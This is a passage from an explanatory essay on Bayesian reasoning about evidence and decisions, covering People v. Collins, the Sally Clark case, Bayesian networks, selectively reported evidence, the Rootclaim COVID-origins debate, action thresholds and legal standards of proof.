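When the items are independent, the words "given the first" can be dropped. Two air-raid watchers who both see real bombers will tend to agree, but their reports still count in full if the raid is the only reason they agree.

The warehouse facts probably overlap. An honest man who has bought a new car on credit is likely to volunteer for night shifts to pay for it, so someone who already knows about the car learns little from the shifts. If the ten facts formed five such pairs, and the second fact in each pair added nothing, their combined ratio would be 7.6 and the probability would be 7%.

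A Los Angeles prosecutor ignored overlap in a robbery trial in 1964. Someone had pushed Juanita Brooks to the ground in an alley and taken her purse. She saw a young blonde woman running away, and a neighbour saw a white woman with a blonde ponytail get into a yellow car driven by a Black man with a beard and moustache. The police arrested Malcolm and Janet Collins, who fitted the description. Because the identifications were shaky, the prosecutor called a mathematics instructor and had him assume these figures:

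| Feature | Assumed frequency |
|---|---|
| Partly yellow car | 1 in 10 |
| Man with a moustache | 1 in 4 |
| Woman with a ponytail | 1 in 10 |
| Woman with blonde hair | 1 in 3 |
| Black man with a beard | 1 in 10 |
| Interracial couple in a car | 1 in 1,000 |

Five of the six are weak evidence, with ratios between 3 and 10, but the product is 1 in 12 million. The jury convicted.

The California Supreme Court reversed Malcolm Collins's conviction. In *People v. Collins*, Sullivan (1968) pointed out that the prosecutor had made up all six probabilities, offered no evidence for them, and not proved that the features were independent. Beards and moustaches are plainly not independent. If nine in ten bearded men also have a moustache, about 1 man in 11 has both, not 1 in 40, and that correction alone changes the prosecution's figure from 1 in 12 million to about 1 in 3.3 million.

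Sullivan also argued that even a correct figure would not identify the robbers, because there was a chance of over 40% that at least one other couple in the area matched. That chance is 42% if the area had 12 million couples, but about 8% if it had two million. His other doubt, that the witnesses might have misdescribed the robbers, is harder to answer, because multiplying frequencies does not allow for possibilities such as the driver wearing a false beard.

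### The Sally Clark case

Sally Clark, an English solicitor, lost two baby sons, Christopher in December 1996 at 11 weeks and Harry in January 1998 at 8 weeks. In November 1999 a jury convicted her of murdering both. The paediatrician Roy Meadow had testified that the chance of a sudden infant death (SIDS, or cot death) in a family like hers was 1 in 8,543, and that the chance of two was that figure squared, about 1 in 73 million.

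Squaring the figure assumes that one cot death in a family makes another no more likely. But the same genes and surroundings could contribute to both deaths, and *How general is the natural frequency effect?* cites an estimate that a cot death is 4.3 times as likely in a family that has already had one. That changes 1 in 73 million to about 1 in 17 million, which would have sounded almost as unlikely to a jury.

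The larger mistake was to consider only one side of the likelihood ratio. Two murders by the same mother are also extremely rare. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy supposes, for illustration, that mothers kill 100 of every million babies born in a year. Squaring that rate gives 1 in 100 million for two murders, so even on Meadow's figure, two cot deaths would be about 1.4 times as likely. Squaring is just as doubtful here, since a mother who has killed one baby is presumably more likely to kill another. The comparison also leaves out other causes of death and all the medical evidence.

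Combining that evidence by hand is difficult, because some items depend on others and some bear on only one of the deaths. A Bayesian network organises the calculation. Each claim or item of evidence becomes a node in a diagram, and an arrow joins two nodes when one directly affects the probability of the other. A missing arrow is a claim of independence that anyone can inspect and dispute. Every node has a table giving its probability for each state of the nodes that point to it. Someone enters the known evidence, and software computes the probability of every other node.

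The diagram greatly reduces the number of probabilities a juror needs. With ten yes-or-no facts and no assumptions about independence, a juror would need 1,023 probabilities for a guilty defendant and another 1,023 for an innocent one. If the facts were completely independent, the juror would need only ten of each. A network falls in between, because it requires extra probabilities only where the facts affect one another.

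Norman Fenton and Martin Neil built a network for the Clark case. Each baby has a node for the cause of death, murder or SIDS, with arrows to nodes for bruising and signs of disease. Another arrow runs from the first baby's cause of death to the second's, so the network doesn't assume, as Meadow did, that the deaths were independent. The results in the table come from the Stanford Encyclopedia, and the last column adds a calculation of how much each item changed the odds.

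| Evidence entered | Probability of guilt | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.9% | |
| Bruising on the first baby | 28.9% | 4.7 |
| No signs of disease in the first baby | 30.9% | 1.1 |
| Bruising on the second baby | 69.1% | 5.0 |
| No signs of disease in the second baby | 70.2% | 1.05 |

All four items are weak, and together they raise the probability of guilt to 70%, which is too low to convict. If the first baby is then found to have had a disease, the probability falls to 0.46%, and the odds fall by a factor of about 500. Signs of disease in both babies would reduce the probability to 0.09%.

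The real evidence of disease concerned Harry, the second baby. The pathologist had received abnormal results from tests on Harry's samples and told neither the lawyers nor the other doctors. After the results came to light, the Court of Appeal quashed both convictions in January 2003. Lord Justice Kay (2003), in *Clark, R v*, wrote that the undisclosed results were the main reason. He also wrote that the 1 in 73 million figure very probably exaggerated how rare two such deaths are, and that the figure alone would likely have been enough to overturn the verdicts.

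Networks still need probabilities, and someone else could choose different ones from those Fenton and Neil chose. *A comparison of graphical methods* (2024) includes a network for part of the Meredith Kercher murder case, with linked nodes for the knives and the testimony, but most of its probabilities are blank. Such a diagram can show which facts overlap, but not how probable anything is.

A network also doesn't help if nobody notices the assumption. Charles Feeny, a barrister, and Carolina Stamboulid, who works with expert witnesses, argue in Legal Futures' *Similar miscarriage of justice to Sally Clark case "could still occur"* that the danger remains wherever an expert relies on specialist assumptions that lawyers and jurors cannot easily see.

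### Items that somebody picked

Suppose the ten warehouse facts came from an investigator the manager hired to look into the employee. The investigator checks many things, such as the employee's spending, hours and answers to questions. Each check has a 30% chance of turning up something suspicious if the employee is a thief and a 20% chance if he is honest. A suspicious result therefore has a ratio of 1.5, and an innocent-looking one has a ratio of 70% divided by 80%, or 0.875. The investigator reports ten suspicious results and leaves out the rest.

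| Checks made | Suspicious results expected (honest man / thief) | Combined ratio of all the results | Probability that he is the thief |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 / 3 | 58 | 37% |
| 20 | 4 / 6 | 15 | 13% |
| 40 | 8 / 12 | 1.05 | 1.0% |
| 50 | 10 / 15 | 0.28 | 0.3% |

The manager receives the same report of ten suspicious results in every row. If the investigator made 40 checks, ten is about halfway between the number expected from an honest man and the number expected from a thief, so the results don't favor either conclusion. If he made 50, they are evidence that the man is honest.

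The manager can suspect this from the report alone. On these figures, ten checks of a real thief would all come out suspicious only about once in 170,000 tries. A list of ten suspicious facts, with none pointing to innocence, is therefore much more likely to come from a long search than a short one, and the 37% in the first row is almost never the right answer.

The remedy is to treat the report itself as the evidence, and to compare the probability that this person would report these items if the claim were true with the probability if it were false. If an investigator has to bring back ten suspicious facts and could find ten about anybody, his report has a likelihood ratio of 1. The manager could ask the investigator how many things he checked, or have him run the same checks on an employee whom nobody suspects.

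The Clark prosecution listed seven similarities between the two deaths, which it said went far beyond coincidence. Kay thought four of them did not significantly indicate murder. For example, both babies died within a few weeks of birth, but that is when babies are most vulnerable, and both were alone with their mother, as babies often are. The father was out on the night of one death and due to travel the day after the other, and Kay remarked that "some imprecise similarity of this kind could always be found" in family life. A fifth similarity, that both babies had just fed well, was doubtful because the post-mortem on Harry had found no sign of a recent meal. Only the evidence of earlier abuse and of recent injury could have supported the murder case, if the jury accepted it.

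A person can filter evidence without meaning to deceive. The pathologist left Harry's test results out of his report because he had considered them and decided that they did not matter. The judges described his approach as "If I can discount it, nobody else need consider it", but they accepted that he honestly believed in the prosecution's case.

A wide search does no harm if the searcher reports all of it. Police compared DNA from the 1972 attack on Diana Sylvester with a database of 338,000 profiles, and only John Puckett's matched. About one man in 1.1 million would match by chance. The defence expert multiplied that by the size of the database and estimated a chance of about one in three that someone in it would match by coincidence. Her method followed a 1996 report by the US National Research Council.

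Critics replied that the question was whether Puckett left the DNA, and that testing other people does not make an innocent Puckett more likely to match. The search slightly strengthens the case against him, because it rules out everyone else in the database. If two million men, including everyone in the database, could have committed the crime, the match alone would raise his probability from 1 in 2 million to about 35%, and ruling out the others would raise it to about 40%. The match is strong evidence, but a court should still hesitate if there is little else against him, because the prior probability was so low. Unlike the warehouse manager, the court knows how many people the police checked and what they found.

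Often nobody can find out how wide the search was. Peter McCluskey, an investor, deals with this by ignoring whole classes of persuasive material. His example is the praise Enron received before it collapsed in 2001. Commentators wrote, accurately, that people had repeatedly called it the most innovative company in the country. The praise tempted him to buy the shares, but the commentators did not say who had given Enron this reputation or whether innovative companies make good investments.

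McCluskey reasons that some people gain in trading by misleading others. If he notices a fact only because somebody thought it would mislead him, updating on it will probably make his beliefs less accurate, so he prefers to give it no weight. He still reads financial statements and company press releases, since accounting rules and the threat of lawsuits make them harder to manipulate.

An ideal Bayesian would not need such a rule, because she would know how the persuader chose the material and could account for that exactly. An investor who doesn't know this can't tell whether a given piece of praise should raise or lower his estimate. A sensible guess is then a likelihood ratio of 1, which leaves his estimate unchanged and lets him skip the material.

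### Small errors that compound

Even if the warehouse facts are independent and nobody picked them, the manager still has to guess the likelihood ratio of each one. If each ratio is 1.2, the combined ratio is about 6 and the probability is 6%. If each is 1.8, the probability is 78%. Few people could say with confidence whether a vague answer about a missing pallet has a ratio of 1.2, 1.5 or 1.8.

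The error grows this fast only when the guesses are all wrong in the same direction. Mistaking 1.2 for 1.5 is an error of about one deciban. Ten such errors in the same direction add up to almost ten decibans, a factor of 9. If each guess were equally likely to be too high or too low, the errors would partly cancel, and the total would typically be off by about three decibans, a factor of 2.

But one person usually makes all the guesses, and a manager who dislikes the employee will overrate every fact against them. Augenblick and colleagues found a slight overreaction with playing cards, where people treated a ratio of 1.5 as about 1.6. Over ten items, even that would raise the final probability from 37% to 53%.

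Excessive caution in each estimate can also add up to a large error. The blog Astral Codex Ten gives the example of someone who lists a hundred ways the sun might fail to rise tomorrow, including an asteroid, a nova and a prank by whoever is simulating the universe, and gives each a 1% chance. Multiplying 99% by itself a hundred times leaves only a 37% chance that the sun will rise.

A partial remedy is to repeat the calculation with the lowest and highest ratios that seem reasonable, as judges can with a range of priors. The manager would then report a range from 6% to 78%, which reflects his uncertainty but is too wide to help much. He could also estimate a single ratio for all ten facts together, by asking how often an honest employee would look this suspicious, and compare the two answers. The best check is a record of earlier estimates in cases where the truth came out, because it would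 reveal a consistent bias.

### The Rootclaim debate

A public debate about the origin of COVID-19 tested how well this kind of calculation works on a hard question. Saar Wilf, an Israeli entrepreneur, had founded Rootclaim, a project that applies Bayes' rule to disputed questions by multiplying likelihood ratios. To estimate whether Vladimir Putin has cancer, for example, Rootclaim started from the rate among Russian men in their sixties and adjusted for evidence such as his swollen face (six times as common in cancer patients) and his full head of hair (half of patients lose theirs). It concluded with 86% confidence that he does not have cancer.

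Wilf offered to bet $100,000 on any of Rootclaim's conclusions, including that the virus had leaked from a laboratory in Wuhan. Peter Miller, a programmer and physics student, accepted the bet, though the money was a large part of his savings. He argued that the virus had passed naturally from animals to people.

Astral Codex Ten's *Practically-A-Book Review* describes the contest. Its author, Scott Alexander, held the stakes for a fee. In each of three sessions, both sides argued for an hour and a half and then answered questions for three hours. The contestants agreed on two judges: Will van Treuren, who has a Stanford doctorate and a background in bacteriology and immunology, and Eric Stansifer, an applied mathematician with experience in modelling viruses. Each judge received $5,000 for about 100 hours of work.

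Miller's main evidence was that the first confirmed patient worked at the Huanan seafood market, which sold live wild animals, and that half of the first 40 patients had links to it. Wilf's side relied on the presence of a coronavirus laboratory in the city and on the furin cleavage site, an unusual insertion in the virus's genes that helps the virus infect human airways. Both judges decided for Miller.

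Both also wrote out a Bayesian calculation, but neither relied on it much. Stansifer doubted that the method was appropriate for the question. Van Treuren reached the same answer by intuition and by calculation, and thought that Bayesian methods "maximize legibility, not objectivity", because people still use intuition to choose the numbers.

Alexander compared six calculations of the odds, by Wilf, Miller, the two judges, himself and another viewer, Daniel Filan. The highest odds were about 10²³ times the lowest. Much of that gap comes from a slide on which Miller multiplied some twenty factors and put the lab leak at about 1 in 5 × 10²⁵. A later post, Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Comments On The Lab Leak Debate*, accepts that he was entirely "trolling".

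Without Miller, the estimates still differed by about seven orders of magnitude. The judges and the two viewers, who had not bet on the result, differed by a factor of 50. A gap that large is enough to put one analyst at 12% and another at 88%. The gap did not matter here only because all four leaned strongly towards a natural origin.

The calculations had all three kinds of fault. One argument against the leak was that engineers would have been unlikely to choose such an odd form of the furin site and unlikely to add an extra amino acid in front of it. If those chances are 1 in 10 and 1 in 20, multiplying them gives 1 in 200. But this treats the choices as independent, and a scientist who does one odd thing with a virus may well do another, perhaps because she is trying to imitate nature. Selection was also a problem, because a virus has so many features that some will look like remarkable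 coincidences. If each of fifty independent features has a 1-in-50 chance of looking odd, there is a 64% chance that at least one will.

The analysts also made ordinary mistakes. Alexander's first calculation contained errors and put the probability of a natural origin at 99.999%. He planned to ignore that result and keep his own estimate of about 90%. Correcting the errors lowered the calculated probability to 95%.

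Wilf accepted that he had lost the bet but not that he was wrong, and Rootclaim raised its probability of a lab leak. Wilf (2024), in *Rootclaim's COVID-19 Origins debate results*, complained that his side had deliberately avoided extreme numbers while Miller had not, so judges who roughly averaged the two sides' numbers were bound to favour Miller. For example, Miller put the chance that the market would be the first place to show cases after a leak at 1 in 10,000, because about one resident in 10,000 worked there. Wilf said he could have put the chance of the furin site evolving naturally at one in a million, but had used 1 in 20 to allow for mistakes in his own reasoning. On their own, these two items favour a natural origin by 500 to 1 if the furin site figure is 1 in 20, but a leak by 100 to 1 if it is one in a million.

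He also disputed the market figure. In comments to Alexander, he argued that a busy indoor market is a likely place for an early cluster whatever the virus's origin. He put the chance of a cluster there at no less than 1% after a leak and, because earlier outbreaks had seldom begun at markets, below 3% after a natural spillover. The ratio would then be about 3 rather than 10,000. Miller answered that the virus had spread no faster at the market than elsewhere, so nothing about the place explained the cluster.

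Wilf is right that the two sides' numbers can be compared only if both allow for mistakes, though the judges deny that the numbers decided the case. But the size of the allowance is a guess. Alexander cut the market's ratio from 10,000 to 500, partly because Wilf disagreed so strongly, and he had no formula for choosing 500. In a second reply in *COVID origins debate*, Wilf (2024) said that Alexander had not had time to study Rootclaim's analysis properly. Alexander suggested that a better test than another debate would be for Wilf to train five people in the method and see whether they reach the same answers independently.

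The verdict did not establish where the virus came from. It also provides little evidence about whether Bayesian calculation does worse than ordinary judgment, since people who never calculate disagree just as strongly about COVID-19, and nobody can measure how much they disagree.

### Discount or ignore?

Ignoring weak evidence can also mislead, because it has the same effect as giving each item a likelihood ratio of exactly 1, which is an estimate and may be wrong. The table shows how strong the ten warehouse facts are as evidence under different assumptions.

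| Assumption about the ten facts | Probability that he is the thief |
|---|---|
| Independent, not picked, and worth 1.5 each | 37% |
| Five overlapping pairs | 7% |
| Independent but worth only 1.2 each | 6% |
| Five overlapping pairs, worth 1.2 per pair | 2.5% |
| The suspicious results from 40 checks | 1.0% |
| Ignored | 1% |

Overlapping or overestimated evidence should be discounted, sometimes heavily, but it isn't worthless. Two cameras on one doorway are at least as good as one, and ten facts with a cautious likelihood ratio of 1.2 each still multiply the odds that a suspicion is true by about six. A manager who ignored those facts would make a larger error than one who used the cautious ratios.

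Selection is different because it can cancel the evidence or reverse what it supports. When a persuader chose the items and nobody can find out what he left out, ignoring them is often the best a reader can do. That choice rests on a judgment about the source, so it doesn't extend to weak evidence gathered in other ways, such as the reports of five watchers whose job was to report every aircraft they saw.

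It also helps to compare the sum with the likely error. The warehouse facts add up to nearly 18 decibans, and overrating each fact by one deciban would account for about 10 of those decibans, leaving about 8. If the facts had added up to only 5 decibans, a 10-deciban error could have meant that they really pointed the other way, and the manager would have had no good reason to move from 1%.

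## What to do at a given probability

A manager who puts the chance that an employee is stealing at 37% could check the stockroom more often, question the employee, dismiss him or go to the police. That probability may justify the first step but not the last. In decision theory, each step has its own action threshold, the probability above which it is worth taking.

The threshold comes from comparing two expected costs. Acting is a mistake only if the claim is false, so the expected cost of acting is the probability that the claim is false multiplied by the cost of that mistake. Holding back is a mistake only if the claim is true, so its expected cost is the probability that the claim is true multiplied by the cost of missing it. Acting is better when its expected cost is lower, and rearranging that condition gives a simple rule:

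act if: odds on the claim > cost of wrongly acting ÷ cost of wrongly holding back

If wrongly acting is as bad as wrongly failing to act, the threshold for acting is 50%. If it is 9 times as bad, the threshold is odds of 9 to 1, or 90%, and if it is 10 times as bad, the threshold is about 91%. Only the ratio matters, so the two harms can be measured in any unit. Each harm is how much worse the mistake is than the right decision in the same circumstances, so it already includes the benefit of getting things right.

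The friend who stays polite to Wulky Wilkinsen at a probability of 2% is following this rule. On this view, a court's standard of proof is one action threshold among many, and it governs what the court does rather than what anyone believes. For instance, granting asylum at a one-in-ten risk makes sense if wrongly refusing a refugee is nine times as bad as wrongly accepting someone who was safe.

### One suspicion, three thresholds

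Suppose the trustees of a small charity think there is a 30% chance that their treasurer is stealing. They can ask him for receipts, suspend him or have him prosecuted. In this example, offending an honest treasurer by asking for receipts does 1 unit of harm, letting a theft continue does 20, wrongly suspending the treasurer does 20, and wrongly prosecuting him does 200.

| Step | Cost if he is honest | Cost of not taking it if he is stealing | Threshold | Justified at 30%? |
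|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for receipts | 1 | 20 | 5% | Yes |
| Suspend him | 20 | 20 | 50% | No |
| Prosecute him | 200 | 20 | 91% | No |

At 30%, asking has an expected cost of 0.7 × 1 = 0.7, and doing nothing has an expected cost of 0.3 × 20 = 6. Suspending him has an expected cost of 14 and prosecuting him 140, so both are worse than doing nothing. The trustees don't have to decide whether they believe he is a thief. If the probability later rises to 60%, they should suspend him but not prosecute.

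The 91% threshold is based on the assumption that a prosecution ends in conviction. If a trial would clear most innocent people, a mistaken prosecution does less harm, and the threshold for bringing charges is lower than the threshold for convicting.

### Finding out more first

The trustees can also use the receipts to decide whether to suspend the treasurer. Suppose an honest treasurer can produce them 90% of the time, while a thief can do so by forgery 20% of the time. Missing receipts then have a likelihood ratio of 80% divided by 10%, or 8, and raise the probability of theft from 30% to 77%, which justifies suspending him. Receipts in good order have a ratio of 20% divided by 90%, or 0.22, and lower it to 9%, which is too low to justify suspension.

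Suppose a hundred charities are in this position and 30 of their treasurers are thieves. If no charity asks for receipts or suspends anyone, all 30 thieves stay in post, for a total loss of 600 units. If every charity asks, and suspends the treasurer when receipts are missing, they remove 24 thieves, leave 6 in post and wrongly suspend 7 honest people. Those 13 mistakes cause a loss of 260, and offending the 70 honest treasurers adds 70. The total is 330, so asking reduces the average loss per charity by 2.7 units.

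The calculation also raises the probability of theft above which asking for a receipt is worthwhile, from 5% to about 16%. The 5% figure was based on the assumption that asking always stops a theft, but thieves sometimes forge receipts and honest people sometimes lose them.

Evidence that cannot change a decision is no use for making it. Suppose a former colleague's opinion of the treasurer would have a likelihood ratio of 1.5 in one direction or the other. It would move the probability to 39% or 22%, and the trustees would not suspend him in either case, so they have no reason to call the colleague for that opinion alone. But three equally strong, independent opinions, all unfavourable, would take the probability to 59%. Anyone deciding whether to collect weak evidence therefore has to consider the whole inquiry, because items that look useless individually may change the decision together.

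### Blackstone's ten guilty men

The English jurist William Blackstone wrote in the 1760s that it is "better that ten guilty persons escape than that one innocent suffer". If this means that a wrongful conviction is ten times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, a jury should convict when the probability of guilt is above 91%. John Adams used a ratio of five when defending British soldiers after the Boston Massacre in 1770, and *Taking Beyond a Reasonable Doubt Seriously* also mentions ratios of 20 and 99. These three ratios correspond to thresholds of 83%, 95% and 99%.

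American judges often quote such ratios. Pi, Parisi and Luppi (2020) collected examples from state and federal courts. They treat the ratios as the judges' own estimates of the costs, and want judges to work out the matching percentage and give it to jurors.

Blackstone's remark can also express a hope that courts will make ten wrongful acquittals for every wrongful conviction. The psychologist Michael DeKay explained in *The Difference between Blackstone-Like Error Ratios and Probabilistic Standards of Proof* that a 91% threshold does not ensure this ratio. Similarly, a 90% threshold does not ensure a ratio of nine, even if juries convict whenever the probability of guilt is above 90% and their probabilities are accurate.

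| Defendants tried | Innocent people convicted | Guilty people acquitted | Acquittal errors per conviction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 at 95%, 100 at 80% | 5 | 80 | 16 |
| 100 at 95%, 100 at 10% | 5 | 10 | 2 |
| 100 at 99%, 100 at 50% | 1 | 50 | 50 |

Each row uses the same threshold, and the errors differ because the defendants differ. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a 90% threshold ensures only that, on average, no more than 10% of convictions and no more than 90% of acquittals are mistaken.

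A court that uses a 50% threshold makes the fewest mistakes on average. David Kaye, an American scholar of scientific evidence, showed that this is true whatever mix of cases comes to trial. If the probability of guilt or liability is p, a finding against the defendant has a probability of one minus p of being wrong, and a finding for him has a probability of p. Choosing the likelier side in every case therefore gives the smallest expected number of errors. *Standards and Methods of Proof* (2025) illustrates this for civil trials with two overlapping curves, one for cases that plaintiffs deserve to win and one for cases that defendants deserve to win. The errors are the parts of the curves on the wrong side of 0.50.

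A court that cares about the kind of mistake as well as the number should not use a 50% threshold for every decision. In the first row of the table, that threshold would convict everybody and produce 25 errors instead of 85, but all 25 would be innocent people sent to prison. If each wrongful conviction counts nine times as much as a wrongful acquittal, the weighted total is 225 for the 25 errors and only 125 for the 85.

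### What judges and jurors say the number is

Since the late 1960s, researchers have asked judges and jurors what probability they require for proof. Simon and Mahan (1971), in *Quantifying Burdens of Proof*, played a recorded homicide trial to 69 jurors from an Illinois county court and 88 sociology students, and compared their answers with those from a postal survey of judges. McCauliff (1982), in *Burdens of Proof*, sent a questionnaire to every federal judge, and about 170 gave figures for each of the main standards. *Legal Standards By The Numbers* (2016) reports the answers of 124 judges, nearly all from state trial courts, who filled in a form at training conferences.

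| Average answer | Beyond reasonable doubt | Preponderance of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Judges, Simon and Mahan | 89% | 61% |
| Jurors, Simon and Mahan | 79% | 77% |
| Students, Simon and Mahan | 89% | 76% |
| Federal judges, McCauliff | 90% | 55% |
| Judges, *Legal Standards By The Numbers* | 90% | 54% |

The judges' average for the criminal standard has barely changed in four decades and corresponds to a cost ratio of about 9. The jurors' 79% corresponds to a ratio below 4. The jurors also wanted almost as much certainty to find someone negligent as to convict someone of a crime, so they might reach nearly the same verdicts under either standard.

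Individual answers varied widely around the averages. About one in six of the jurors would have convicted at 50% or less. Twenty-one of the federal judges put reasonable doubt at 100%, which would make it impossible to convict anybody if they applied it literally.

McCauliff also asked about the standards for police officers. Reasonable suspicion, which lets an officer briefly stop and frisk someone, averaged 30%. Probable cause, which can justify an arrest or a search, averaged 45%. Clear and convincing evidence averaged 75%. The figures rise with the harm a mistake does to an innocent person, much as the trustees' thresholds do. The judges in the 2016 article agreed less about the lower standards than about the ones that decide trials. Their average for probable cause was 50%, close to their figure for preponderance, although the law treats probable cause as easier to satisfy.

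A judge who gives jurors such a number risks a retrial. In *McCullough v. State* (1983), a Nevada trial judge had described the standards to prospective jurors on a scale from zero to ten, with probable cause at about one, the civil standard at just over five and reasonable doubt at about "seven and a half". The jury convicted the defendant, but the Supreme Court of Nevada ordered a new trial. It called reasonable doubt "inherently qualitative" and said that attempts to quantify it could lower the prosecution's burden and were likely to confuse.

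The trial judge's number was too low for most of his colleagues. In the earlier survey by Simon and Mahan, 86% of judges wanted more than 7.5 out of 10. That is a reason to give jurors a higher number, but it doesn't show that numbers confuse people. *Defining the Standard of Proof in Jury Instructions*, a review by the psychologist Dorothy Kagehiro, reports some evidence that they don't. When instructions stated the standard as a probability, mock jurors found for plaintiffs less often as the standard became stricter. Verbal definitions alone did not have this effect. Laurence Tribe's objection that a society should not announce how many innocent people it is willing to convict would still apply even if jurors understood the numbers.

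In 2004, the District of Columbia's highest court overturned a finding of guilt against a boy whom a robbery victim had identified from a photograph. She rated her certainty at "seven or eight" out of ten, and there was no other evidence. The majority ruled as it did partly because nearly all the judges in a 1971 survey had put the threshold for proof beyond reasonable doubt higher than that. The dissenting judge called the search for a number "fool's gold". Whether or not the outcome was right, the court treated a witness's rating of her own confidence as if it were the probability that the boy was guilty. The two can differ, since people who say "seven" might be right nine times in ten or only half the time.

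English judges tell jurors to convict only if they are "sure". *The Crown Court Compendium and the criminal standard of proof* (McKeown, 2022) cites a survey by Michael Zander, an English legal scholar, in which three quarters of the public said they would need a probability of at least 90% and 5% would accept less than 70%. *Comprehension of "sure" as the description of the criminal standard of proof* (McKeown, Keane and Stares, 2025) reports a survey of 1,152 people eligible for jury service. According to the New Law Journal's *How sure is 'sure' enough?* (2026), 76% thought they had to be "absolutely certain", 51% thought that any doubt at all required an acquittal, and 10% thought "probable" was enough.

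English juries convict plenty of people, so many of those who said "absolutely certain" probably mean something looser in a real case. *Instructions on Reasonable Doubt* (Dhami, Lundrigan and Mueller-Johnson) summarises research suggesting that a single person may take the standard to cover anything from about 50% to over 90%. McKeown and colleagues think judges should always tell jurors what degree of probability can justify a guilty verdict, and Zander (2026), in *Reasonable doubt?*, wants an expert committee to consider whether jurors need more help.

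### Paying in proportion to the probability

Unlike a verdict of guilty or not guilty, damages can be scaled to a probability. Suppose a hospital was slow to treat a hundred patients, who all became disabled and lost £100,000 each. In every case there is a 30% chance that the delay caused the disability and a 70% chance that it would have happened anyway. A court could apply the civil standard and award nothing, or it could award each patient 30% of the loss.

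| | All or nothing | In proportion |
|---|---|---|
| Harm the hospital caused | £3 million | £3 million |
| Amount it pays | £0 | £3 million |
| Money in the wrong hands | £3 million | £4.2 million |
| Largest mistake in any one case | £100,000 | £70,000 |

The proportional award makes the hospital pay for exactly the harm it did, which gives it the right incentive to be quicker next time. The all-or-nothing rule gives it no incentive at a probability of 30%, and at 60% it would pay £10 million for £6 million of harm. But the proportional award gives every patient the wrong amount. At 30%, thirty patients receive £70,000 too little and seventy receive £30,000 that the hospital did not owe them. Kaye's result also applies to money, so the all-or-nothing rule never misallocates more than the proportional rule does. The choice between the rules depends on whether one minds a few large mistakes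 more than many smaller ones, and on how much the award is supposed to influence future conduct.

English law took the all-or-nothing approach in a 1987 case about a boy who injured his hip in a fall. His hospital missed the injury for several days, and the trial judge found that prompt treatment would have given him a 25% chance of avoiding permanent damage. The judge awarded him a quarter of full damages, but the House of Lords overturned the award because the fall had probably already made the permanent damage unavoidable. Some American states allow patients to claim for a lost chance of recovery.

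Courts are more willing to award proportional damages when the uncertainty concerns the future, or what would have happened but for the wrong. In *Malec v J. C. Hutton*, decided by the High Court of Australia in 1990, a meatworks employee had caught brucellosis through his employer's negligence and could no longer work. An unrelated back condition might eventually have stopped him working anyway. The court held that his damages should reflect the probability that it would have, unless that probability was below about 1% or above about 99%. The binary rule would still apply to past facts. In contrast, *Re H* lets an English court predict future harm to a child only from proved facts.

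Proportional payment can also help when a claimant knows what harmed her but not who made it. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), a woman sued several manufacturers of a drug her mother had taken during pregnancy, which she blamed for her cancer. Nobody could tell which company had made the pills. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, the California court assigned liability by market share. A company with 30% of the market would pay about 30% of the damages, so over many claimants its payments would come close to the harm its own pills caused. Under the ordinary rule, no company with less than half of the market would pay.

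Criminal law may do something similar, though not openly. Teichman (2018) argues that legislatures have created offences that are easier to prove and carry lighter sentences, so that people whose guilt is less certain still receive some punishment. In his view, penalties end up roughly proportional to the probability that defendants deserve them.

### Who sets the costs

The threshold formula needs a ratio between the harms of a wrongful conviction and a wrongful acquittal, but nobody can measure the harm of imprisoning an innocent person in the same units as the harm of freeing a burglar. A juror who refuses to choose a ratio still acts on one. Building on work by the philosopher Kenny Easwaran, Dale constructs a utility function for a juror who convicts whenever the probability of guilt passes a fixed point, and this juror behaves exactly like someone who chose the ratio deliberately.

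A rough comparison of the harm from each possible mistake is often good enough. The odds that the treasurer is stealing are 3 to 7, or about 0.43, so an action is justified if taking it against an honest man would be less than 0.43 times as bad as failing to take it against a thief. Asking for receipts clearly meets this condition, and prosecuting clearly does not. Only suspension is open to argument, because it is justified if leaving a thief in post would be more than about 2.3 times as bad as suspending an honest man.

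The objection that the ratio may vary from one defendant to the next is harder to answer. Prison does more damage to a man with small children than to a man with no family, so the formula would let a court convict the man with no family on weaker evidence. A defendant with a long record is more likely to offend again, which makes acquitting him more harmful and lowers the threshold for convicting him, although his record may already have raised the probability that he is guilty. Most people would consider it unjust for a court to vary its threshold in these ways.

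One reply is that lawmakers should choose the ratio in advance for a whole class of cases, so that no judge weighs one person's life against another's. Kaplow (2024), a Harvard economist and lawyer, distinguishes how likely a defendant is to be liable from how strong the law should require the evidence to be. A low burden of proof deters more wrongdoing, but it also discourages people from harmless activities that might look suspicious, and most of those people never go to court. Lawmakers can take them into account when setting a general rule, unlike a judge who considers only the two parties.

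That still leaves the question of whether the class should be all crimes or each crime separately. Ross, in *The Philosophy of Legal Proof*, points out that it may be better to free ten murderers than to execute one innocent person, but hardly better to free ten murderers than to fine one innocent person £100 for stealing a chocolate bar. He doesn't think equality before the law rules out different standards, since many countries already give serious cases a jury and minor ones a single judge. People's thresholds also vary a little by crime. The judges in the 1971 survey averaged 92% for murder and 87% for petty larceny, and the jurors averaged 86% and 74%.

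The philosopher Larry Laudan uses the same kind of reasoning to argue for a lower criminal standard. Some guilty people whom courts acquit go on to hurt others, and he thinks the traditional ratios leave out those victims. Ross answers that the argument works at most for crimes with high reoffending rates. He also objects that the formula could require less proof for murder than for shoplifting if murderers often killed again and long sentences reliably stopped them.

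Ross thinks harsher punishment should raise the standard of proof, but the danger of freeing a guilty person should not lower it. A court tells the public that it may blame the defendant for a particular act when it convicts him, but makes no promise about his future when it acquits him. Ross would want stronger proof of theft in a country that cut off thieves' hands than in one that fined them.

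This avoids the perverse result about murder, but if wrongful acquittals carry no weight, the best threshold is 100%, and courts would convict nobody. Ross requires only enough evidence to make belief in guilt rational, given what is at stake for the accused. That still leaves open how much evidence is enough, and the most obvious reason not to demand certainty is the harm done by freeing the guilty.

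## Arguments for degrees of belief and Bayes' rule

The charity's trustees could decide what to do about their treasurer because they could weigh a 30% probability of theft against the harm each mistake would do. They could instead have classed each claim as believed, disbelieved or undecided, as most people do most of the time. Philosophers and mathematicians have given several arguments that a reasoner should hold degrees of belief, make them obey the rules of probability, and revise them by Bayes' rule. Each argument has at least one premise that a sensible person could reject.

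### Bets that lose whatever happens

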